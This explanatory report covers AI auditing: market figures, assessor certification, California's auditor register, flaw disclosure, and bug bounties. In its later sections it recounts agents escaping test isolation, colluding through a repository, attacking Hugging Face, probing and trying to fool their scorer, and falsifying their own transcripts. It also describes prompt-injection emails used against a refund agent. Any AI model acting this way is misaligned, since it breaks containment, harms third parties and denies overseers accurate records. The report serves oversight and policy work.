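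Government institutes can draw on secret intelligence about attackers, and they don't depend on customers. The best-funded is the UK AI Security Institute, which had a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025, according to its website. But the UK government limits the institute's work to security risks from advanced AI, so a retailer can't ask it to test an AI agent that handles refunds.

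Academic and civil-society researchers often audit AI systems without the company's permission. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' face-analysis products from the outside and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. All three companies released better versions within about seven months. Such researchers can publish whatever they find, but they rarely see internal logs, and their funding usually ends with the grant.

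The retailer could hire an accounting firm to check six months of the refund agent's approvals and a specialist to attack the agent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues for combining the two kinds of expertise and warns that neither qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance, but her argument also counts against accounting firms that want to do the whole job themselves.

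### What the British market figures count

Britain has published the most detailed figures on the size of the AI assurance market. The UK government's roadmap put it at more than 524 companies and about 12,500 jobs, with £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of what an industry produces minus what it buys from others) in 2024. The average company has about 24 people working on assurance.

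Most of these people don't audit anything, because the figures define assurance broadly and include companies that sell monitoring software, consultants who write AI policies, and developers that check their own products. The government's earlier market study, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), found only 84 specialised assurance companies among the 524, and a specialist may sell tools rather than audits. The government acknowledged in the roadmap that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market.

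The government also forecast that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to adopting AI, which would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. A government that wants to promote the industry has reason to choose an optimistic scenario, and buyers can't use the figure to judge whether there will be enough competent auditors.

### Certifying people, processes or firms

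A retailer can't easily judge whether an assessor is any good. An assessor who sends 400 feeble emails and one who sends 400 clever ones can both report that no attack succeeded. The roadmap considers three ways for an outside body to help:

- Certify the person. The tester passes an examination or shows relevant experience, and can lose the title for misconduct.
- Certify the process. An outside body approves the method, such as the way a firm designs and scores its prompt-injection tests.
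- Accredit the firm. UKAS or a similar body examines whether the whole organisation is competent and impartial.

The government chose to start with individual assessors rather than certify processes or accredit firms. It found that process certification can be slow and expensive, and that assessors often combine several processes to suit one client. Certifying a process also fixes a method while researchers are still changing theirs, and could suggest agreement where none exists. One set of accreditation requirements would hardly fit all assurance firms, because their services vary so much, and few standards existed to accredit them against.

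Skills were already in short supply. Firms told the government that they struggled to hire people who understood machine learning, law and governance together. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms trained their auditors in-house because outside courses were expensive and had little practical use. No UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates in AI assurance, so employers couldn't easily tell which ones were credible.

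Starting by certifying individual testers is reasonable, but it leaves out much of what makes an audit reliable. A certified tester will still miss things if their employer allows two days for a ten-day job, and the employer will still want to keep its client. The government saw the first steps as preparation and thought it premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately.

### The consortium and the innovation fund

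The plan for a profession moved ahead in June 2026, when a consortium supported by the government's technology department, DSIT, began work. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, chairs it. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that different assurance jobs need, and list the information that assessors need from clients. The roadmap had set the same three tasks. A certification scheme could follow, probably for auditors first.

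techUK is a trade association for technology companies and leads the consortium's industry advisory group. Its members include companies that an auditor may one day have to criticise. They know what information they can realistically provide, but they also have a reason to keep the list short. The consortium should therefore publish any request for information that assessors made and companies rejected.

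The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to test highly capable systems, with a first round in spring 2026. techUK's account of the consortium describes work on innovation and measurement by the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute, but mentions no grants. A previous government wrote the roadmap, so the later steps depend on ministers who didn't make the promises. Even the full £11 million would cover only about 25 to 50 audits at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate.

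### Rules for certifiers and evaluators

Accreditation has advanced fastest for audits of management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies that audit companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, by covering what auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already bars a certification body from advising a client on the management system it certifies.

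These rules make it harder for an incompetent firm to sell cheap ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. But they cover whether a firm can audit procedures well rather than whether it can attack an AI agent well.

Specialist evaluators have written their own standard. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an evaluation's independence, access and transparency. It is voluntary, and evaluators report on their own compliance. It also covers the conditions of an evaluation more than the evaluator's skill, so an evaluator could meet it and still run a poor test.

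BSI, which writes British standards and also sells certification, entered the market for product audits in October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three services:

| BSI scheme | What BSI examines | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric AI | Technical documents, the provider's quality system and, where relevant, models and data, following the EU AI Act's procedure | Preparation for the legal assessment, until the EU route opens to BSI |
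| Performance of language-model applications | The finished application, for qualities such as correct answers, consistency and toxicity | An evaluation of strengths and weaknesses |
| Product risk management | How a developer finds and controls the risks of one product, using NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894 | A certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark |

BSI can't yet issue the certificate that EU law requires for some biometric systems. Only notified bodies, which are assessors designated by a national authority, can issue it, and BSI is still seeking designation. DEKRA, a German rival, gained accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council in March 2026 but hasn't announced designation either. Both have some time, because the EU has postponed the relevant duties until December 2027.

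The performance scheme looks closest to what the retailer needs, since BSI tests the finished application with the customer's own data and instructions. But the qualities that Biometric Update lists describe the text an application produces, so the test, like garak's detectors, could miss a wrongful payment. The retailer should ask BSI to include hostile emails in the test and check the payment records before it treats the result as evidence of security.

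### California's register of AI auditors

On 9 September 2026 California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register for certain auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary status for auditors who have demonstrated more expertise.

From 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs in order to comply with state law. A tester hired to check the controls that keep the retailer's refund agent within California's consumer law probably has to register, but one hired purely to protect the retailer's own money may not.

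This definition could leave much of the market outside the scheme. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) uses New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring software as a cautionary example, because the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. California's law also regulates the title and the transaction more than the quality of the work. Applicants submit their qualifications, a description of their services and a written procedure that refers to recognised standards, all of which the public can then read.

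The conflict-of-interest rules are more substantial. According to a Mondaq guide for lawyers and their clients, an auditor can't take a job in which a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it can't assess its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. A consultant who designed the refund agent's payment rule in March could not audit it in September.

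The law is weaker on jobs after the audit. An earlier draft barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after finishing its audit. The version that passed bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they take part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the client soon afterwards.

Registered auditors must sign and date each report, which must state the audit's scope, results and limits, and how the client should fix any deficiencies. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. These records would help an investigator find out whether an auditor had copied the same evidence into many clients' reports, as the whistleblower alleged in the Delve case.

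Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, and an auditing firm can't punish an employee who blows the whistle. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general. Accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, because they already answer to the California Board of Accountancy. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the board, which must investigate and report back.

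### Voluntary verification organisations

SB 813 lets the same agency designate an auditor as an Independent Verification Organization (IVO). Applicants must show their qualifications and propose the benchmarks and methods they will use. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, which must take account of misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in the IVO's own cyber security. The full law appears in *SB 813* (2026) on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy.

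An IVO can accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. Each year it must report its methods and any relevant changes to its funding to the agency and the legislature. It may redact trade secrets and security details from these documents, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

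Neither law requires any company to hire an auditor. But under SB 813, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests a court may treat the audit as a mitigating factor. The audit could also help the person suing. If the retailer's customers lost money through a flaw that an IVO had reported and the vendor had ignored, the audit would be some of their best evidence.

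Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought parts of them forward through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Date in the law | Date under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria and application process for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Set up the auditor register | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

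Mondaq gives two dates for the register, May 2027 and December 2027. December is more likely correct, because Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* also gives that date. Auditors would then have 13 months to register before the ban begins.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most likely to face these auditors, endorsed both laws, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios report. Neither company has to hire an IVO, and SB 813 gives engineers from competing AI companies seats on the working groups that help the agency identify standards, though the endorsements don't prove that the laws are weak. An earlier draft of SB 813, analysed by a California Assembly committee, would have set up a separate standards and safety commission, but the final law gives the work to an existing agency.

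In November, the agency and four outside experts recommended a much stronger system. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licences of any that lacked independence or expertise. The agency and experts also recommended that the state consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose their own. IVOs would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

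These proposals need new legislation. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom planned another executive order in December to help agencies prepare for new rules before the legislature passes them. Xavier Becerra is about to succeed him as governor, so California's auditors could come under either the voluntary system or the compulsory one.

### A field experiment in Gujarat

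The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from pollution audits of factories in India. The state of Gujarat required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as AI developers usually do now.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 plants, selected at random. For two years, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers checked a random sample of the measurements by repeating them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

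The ordinary auditors had been reporting what their clients wanted. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

Plants with the reformed audits also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This was modest compared with the differences between plants, but it came from changing only the conditions auditors worked under, while the legal limits and penalties stayed the same.

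The experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone, because the treated plants got both, along with repeat measurements and, later, auditors who were paid for accuracy. An AI scheme that copied the central fund but left out the checks might achieve much less.

Money can distort pollution audits and AI audits in the same way, because an assessor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. But the measurements differ. A smoke reading has a unit and a legal limit, and a second engineer can use the same instrument. An AI assessor often chooses the prompts, settings and scorer, and nobody has set an acceptable rate for failures such as wrongful refunds. Two honest assessors may therefore disagree, which makes it easier for a dishonest one to pass off a lenient result as a difference in judgment.

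Random assignment also needs a reasonably large group of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke. If only three teams in the world can test a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, choosing among them at random changes little, and one of them may already be working for a rival developer. Random assignment is much more practical for an ordinary product such as the refund agent, which many more teams could test.

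AI audits are easier to check than factory audits in one respect, because a vendor can preserve an exact copy of an agent, whereas a factory's smoke has blown away by the time a second engineer arrives. Suppose an auditor sends an agent 400 hostile emails and reports no wrongful refunds, and a checker sends 400 emails of the same kind to the same copy and finds six. If both tests were equally good at causing and noticing failures, all six would occur in the checker's test only about once in 65 tries. The checker therefore has a good reason to ask for the auditor's transcripts, and should read them before accusing anyone.

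### Who should pay the auditor

A ban on payment by results, like the one in SB 813, stops only the most direct financial pressure on an assessor. Suppose an assessor earns $500,000 from an audit and expects to do five more for the same developer at the same fee. If a harsh report halves the chance of getting that work, the assessor would lose $1.25 million in expected income, even though no contract ties its pay to the result.

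Even assessors who don't charge can depend on a developer. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run AI models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model it used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers so they can keep working with them. METR needs access as much as other assessors need fees, so replacing the fees developers pay would solve only part of the problem.

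| Who pays | Who normally chooses the assessor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | The company | Money is available now, and the assessor can fit the work to the product | The company can replace a strict assessor |
| A pooled fund | The fund | No single company controls the assessor's income | The companies may influence the fund or leave it |
| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer loses money if it misses an insured risk | It has little reason to look for harm it doesn't cover |
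| The government | A public body | The assessor has no commercial client | Budgets, salaries and political priorities can change |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would select and pay assessors. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the 2025 spending levels Koivula and Tlaie use. An independent non-profit would run the fund. Assessors would have to move on after a set period with one company, and they would have a protected way to report interference.

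The plan deals with the fee well, and the contributions would grow with spending on AI. Its weakest point is that Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an organisation of AI developers, to start the fund. If payment is voluntary, a company that dislikes the fund's assessors can stop contributing. The fund would be more independent if the law required the contributions and the developers couldn't appoint a majority of its board.

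Like UL, the first of Germany's TÜV testing organisations grew out of insurance. It began as an association that more than 20 business owners set up to inspect and insure boilers after a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865. Audits paid for by insurers suit the refund agent, because its losses are frequent enough to count and small enough to insure. They suit frontier AI less well, because an insurer with a $10 million limit on a policy loses no more from a $1 billion disaster than from a $10 million one. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI risks may be too global and interconnected for ordinary insurance incentives.

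Public funding for audits makes the most sense where national security is at stake or the public would bear most of the harm. A government institute can also keep up skills that no company would pay for every year. But it can lose its independence if it needs the developers' permission to see a model, or if ministers want the industry to grow. Governments also have to compete with AI companies for the same staff.

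For ordinary products, a good compromise would let the company pay for the assessment but not choose its assessor. The vendor of the refund agent could pay a fixed fee to a certification body, which would pick one of its approved testers at random. This would copy an important part of the Gujarat experiment without a new government budget. For frontier developers, a compulsory pooled fund looks better, because a small evaluator can depend on a single client for much of its income.

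### An auditor of auditors

Buyers and regulators would also benefit if someone checked the auditors' work. The main model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Arthur Andersen had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. The board now inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine them or stop them from auditing listed companies.

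A similar body for AI could read full audit reports, including the parts the public can't see, and repeat some of the tests. Brundage and colleagues require such a body for their higher assurance levels. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends that overseers test assessors' competence regularly, keep a public register, handle complaints and publish the results of disciplinary cases. It also recommends requiring assessors to carry professional insurance once insurers offer suitable policies.

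The White House accord of September 2026 shows why someone needs these powers. The AI companies that signed it promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore keep the promise with either a thorough examination or an easy questionnaire. Desai's company would gain from stricter qualifications, since it already has accreditations that smaller rivals lack, but the accord does leave these questions open.

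Cost is a fair objection. The accounting board's budget was about $400 million in 2025. Even a simple register is expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version of California's scheme. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the full cost, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A fee that size could drive a five-person evaluator out of the market, though KPMG could easily afford it.

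Supervision doesn't have to shut out small or specialized assessors. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board gets most of its money from listed companies and brokers rather than from the audit firms it inspects. An AI overseer could likewise charge large developers and register small assessors for a token fee. It could also let specialists qualify in one subject, so that an expert in biological risks wouldn't have to prove she can audit payment records.

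Fixed standards are more dangerous while testing methods are still poor. If a board had written its rules when most AI products were chatbots, auditors might still be checking only the replies. Once large audit firms have trained their staff and sold certificates under such rules, they also have a reason to oppose changing them.

This is a good reason not to prescribe test methods yet, but it is a weak argument against supervision. Without deciding which prompts are best, an overseer can punish an assessor for inventing evidence, hiding a conflict of interest or reporting tests it never ran. It can also repeat a random sample of tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. When the results differ, it would learn whether the assessor was careless or the method unreliable, and could later use those cases to write standards.

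Even a well-funded, experienced overseer doesn't guarantee good audits. The accounting board's staff reported that in 39% of the audits they inspected in 2024, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors choose many of the riskier audits, so the share across all audits is probably lower. But these failures occurred in a profession with agreed rules and more than twenty years of inspections. AI auditing has neither, and its overseer would have to recruit inspectors from the same small group of experts who do the audits.

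Assessors are "in use" because customers and developers hire them for regular work, but they differ widely in skill and method, and too few can test frontier models. Supervision of assessors is "experimental". Accreditation bodies already check the certifiers of AI management systems. But for audits of how AI behaves, California's register isn't open, its independent verification organizations (IVOs) don't exist yet, and no outside body routinely repeats an assessor's tests.

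## How are AI flaws and incidents reported and fixed?

If an assessor gets a wrongful refund by sending an AI system an email with instructions hidden in white text, they should tell the vendor first, but other companies usually have the same problem. With ordinary software, the maker confirms the flaw and writes a fix, the flaw gets a CVE number, and customers install the new version. For an AI flaw, this process can fail at any step.

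### Where the software route breaks down

Some companies don't treat AI flaws as vulnerabilities. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks and similar misbehaviour because they weren't separate bugs that it could fix directly. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks. Policies generally covered unauthorised access to data but often left out jailbreaks. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues warned that established disclosure practice and AI security were becoming increasingly disconnected.

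The CVE programme accepts some AI flaws. In 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract a company's confidential data by sending an email, and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. The flaw suited a CVE entry because it affected one product and gave outsiders access to data they had no right to see. Language models' tendency to follow instructions hidden in the text they read is much harder to record as a single flaw, because it affects many products to different degrees.

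It is also unclear who should receive the report. The retailer can switch the refund agent off today, the vendor can add a payment rule, and the developer can train the model to resist such emails. Lauren McIlvenny, the Carnegie Mellon specialist, says that people who find a flaw in one system aren't checking all the other vendors that might share it. A company that uses a faulty component in ordinary software can usually assume that it has a problem. Sharing a model with a flawed product is weaker evidence of a problem, because one vendor's payment software may block a refund that another's lets through. Somebody has to test each product, and nobody has a complete list of the products that use a model anyone can download.

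Severity scores don't capture how widely a flawed AI agent is used. A CVSS base score is the same whether one shop or 5,000 shops run it. A useful report would add the number of exposed products, the attack's success rate and the cost of each attempt.

The success rate also determines how many attempts it takes to confirm a repair. Suppose one email got a refund from an agent in 30% of attempts. If the assessor resends it ten times after the repair and gets no refund, the repair has probably worked, because an unrepaired agent would pass that check only 3% of the time. If the email had worked in 1.5% of attempts, an unrepaired agent would pass 86% of the time. The assessor would need about 200 attempts without a refund to bring that below 5%, and this would test the repair against only that one email.

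### A standard report and legal protection

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes to how AI flaws are reported. Researchers would use a standard report, developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and protect the people who send them, and a shared system would pass each report to everyone affected. McIlvenny is a co-author, as are the founder of Bugcrowd and staff of HackerOne. Both companies sell bounty programmes and would gain if developers adopted the plan.

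The proposal uses the word "flaw" so that people can report a problem without first deciding whether it is a vulnerability. A report on the refund agent would give the version and settings, the date, the steps to reproduce the problem, the 6 wrongful refunds in 400 attempts, who loses money, and which other products may be affected.

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a website where anyone can fill in a form to report a flaw. The site produces a machine-readable report, and the user chooses whether to send it to developers, model-hosting sites, incident databases or government agencies. Reports can go to CERT/CC, the university's coordination centre for software flaws, which can contact all the affected companies and issue CVE numbers. The announcement gives no figures for reports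 received or flaws repaired, so it is too early to say whether the system works.

Legal protection matters most to researchers who test a product without a contract. Testing a company's AI agent can breach its terms of service and possibly anti-hacking laws. The company could sue, or end the research by closing the researcher's account. Under a "safe harbour", the company promises not to punish people who follow set rules, such as leaving other customers' data alone and giving the company time to fix flaws.

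OpenAI and Anthropic both make such promises for security research, and in January 2026 HackerOne published a version for AI research that its customers can adopt. But each promise binds only the company that makes it. The retailer could still threaten to sue a researcher who tricked its refund agent, even if the model's developer had given permission. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that doesn't stop a company from suing.

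### What AI bug bounties pay for

Bug bounties for AI systems have become more common since 2023, but their scope varies widely. The programme Google launched in October 2025 pays up to $30,000, mainly for attacks that make a product leak data or take unauthorised actions. Google handles complaints about harmful answers through a separate feedback channel. It said at the launch that it had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related bugs.

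In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its safeguards on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also published the results of a public challenge held that February, in which four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels and were paid $55,000 in total. OpenAI has run similar bounties for biological misuse, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements, so outsiders learn little from them.

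In March 2026 OpenAI added a bounty for safety problems that its security bounty had excluded, including attacks in which outside text hijacks an agent. To qualify, such an attack has to work at least half the time. This saves OpenAI's staff from investigating results they can't reproduce, but it would exclude an email that got money from a refund agent one time in ten, even though a fraudster could send it repeatedly.

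Bug bounty totals are poor evidence of security. A company that pays for few flaws may have a secure product, narrow rules or rewards too small to attract good researchers. An auditor should ask how many reports the company received, why it rejected any of them and how long each repair took.

### Response teams and databases

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) describes it as the first of its kind. The team works alongside CERT/CC, which has coordinated software fixes since 1988. The AI team can examine a report and bring vendors together, but it can't force them to fix anything.

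The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm that has already happened. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs it, and editors check submissions from the public. It has more than a thousand entries, mostly based on press reports, which rarely cover incidents as small as a wrongful refund of £140. The database is therefore a better guide to what kinds of things go wrong than to how often they do.

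The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing centre, like the ones that banks and hospitals use to warn each other about attacks. CISA, the US cyber security agency, had already rehearsed this kind of sharing, including in one exercise with more than 50 experts from government and industry, according to SecurityWeek. Companies share information more readily in an exercise than after a real incident, when the company with the most information may also expect to be sued.

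### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, tested these arrangements. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work alone in closed environments, but many found a way to communicate with each other, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
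| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI software repository | OpenAI's account, and a transcript that outside investigators read |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI investigates, replaces the repository and restarts its tests | OpenAI's account |
| 8–13 July | About 1,200 agents exchange messages, and about 700 join the attack | Outside investigators' findings |
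| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Public announcement |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible | Public announcement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports | Published reports |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Court filing; no ruling yet |

KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. The public therefore first heard about it from Hugging Face. OpenAI had also missed a chance to prevent the attack. It had repaired the weakness that gave agents administrator access, but the agents still tended to look for other routes, and less than a day after the new tests began, they were using the repository to exchange messages again.

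### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test encouraged the behaviour.

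The agreement excluded the questions a security auditor would probably have asked first: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and whether the planned repairs would prevent another. OpenAI also set the dates the investigators could examine, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later break-in by agents at OpenAI itself.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The investigators also spoke to nine researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also barred its own researchers from using.

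At first, OpenAI provided only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a much larger one. To test its coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the larger set for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. Any auditor who receives evidence chosen by a client can use the same method.

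Access to the agents' reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators, who could see only what happened on their own systems, believed that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, a problem that hiding the answers better would not have solved. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible in this way.

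Some of the evidence was unreliable because the agents had experimented with falsifying their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The investigators found only small, obvious cases but couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. The AI agents that helped the investigators read the transcripts sometimes accepted the attackers' view of events. In one case, the AI analyst didn't make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive.

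OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report beyond a general description of its terms. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their editing decisions. They stand by their findings, but investigators with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

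The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The investigators from METR and Redwood got the interviews and, by their third visit in mid-August, most of the relevant transcripts. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* goes further, calling for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and for a law requiring such investigations after serious incidents if companies won't agree to them. The commenter's model is better for serious cases because the company under investigation shouldn't choose the questions.

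### What California alleges

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint's central claim is that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly reported at most a third of them.

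CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta as calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The 80 incidents counted in the complaint are losses of control, which were not necessarily successful attacks.

The state also alleges that agents accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. It says that on 20 September, OpenAI noticed within minutes that an agent had escaped its sandbox but let the training run continue for another two hours. It accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, and that it has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards.

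The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky. The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000, although it could count violations differently. The lawsuit may matter more for the evidence it produces, because if it goes ahead, the state can seek documents and sworn testimony on subjects that were closed to METR and Redwood.

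### Voluntary reports and legal duties

OpenAI had begun to report more incidents two months before the lawsuit. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from 16 September, it promises regular reports of unintended behaviour by its models. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which are likely to include the most serious ones, have no fixed deadline.

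OpenAI still decides what to disclose. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. OpenAI knew but did not disclose it, and later said that it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. An auditor could check such decisions by comparing OpenAI's internal list of incidents with its published reports.

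California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported injuries from the Hugging Face attack. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' false records met that condition. The state's lawsuit is based on older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

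EU law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code of Practice gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A cyberattack by a model can fall into the five-day category. However, EU duties mostly concern models that a company has put on the market, and the main model in the July attack was an internal research model.

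Neither set of rules would normally cover the refund agent. If it pays fraudsters £20,000, the vendor and retailer can fix the flaw without disclosing it, and other shops will have to discover it themselves.

### How much to publish

Publishing a flaw warns other companies and puts pressure on a vendor that is slow to fix it. It can also give fraudsters an attack to copy. Waiting for a fix before publishing works less well for AI than for ordinary software, because the developer may never fully remove the flaw, and wording that exploits it in one model often works on others. Using that wording may take no technical skill, since an attacker can paste it into an email.

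AI agents can also use what people publish. In July, the agents had read the research paper describing their test, which led them to believe that a scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI had not included that check, but the mistaken belief helped motivate the agents' attempts to falsify records. Keeping such papers secret would make it harder for outsiders to criticise the tests, so developers should instead assume that capable agents will know how a published test works.

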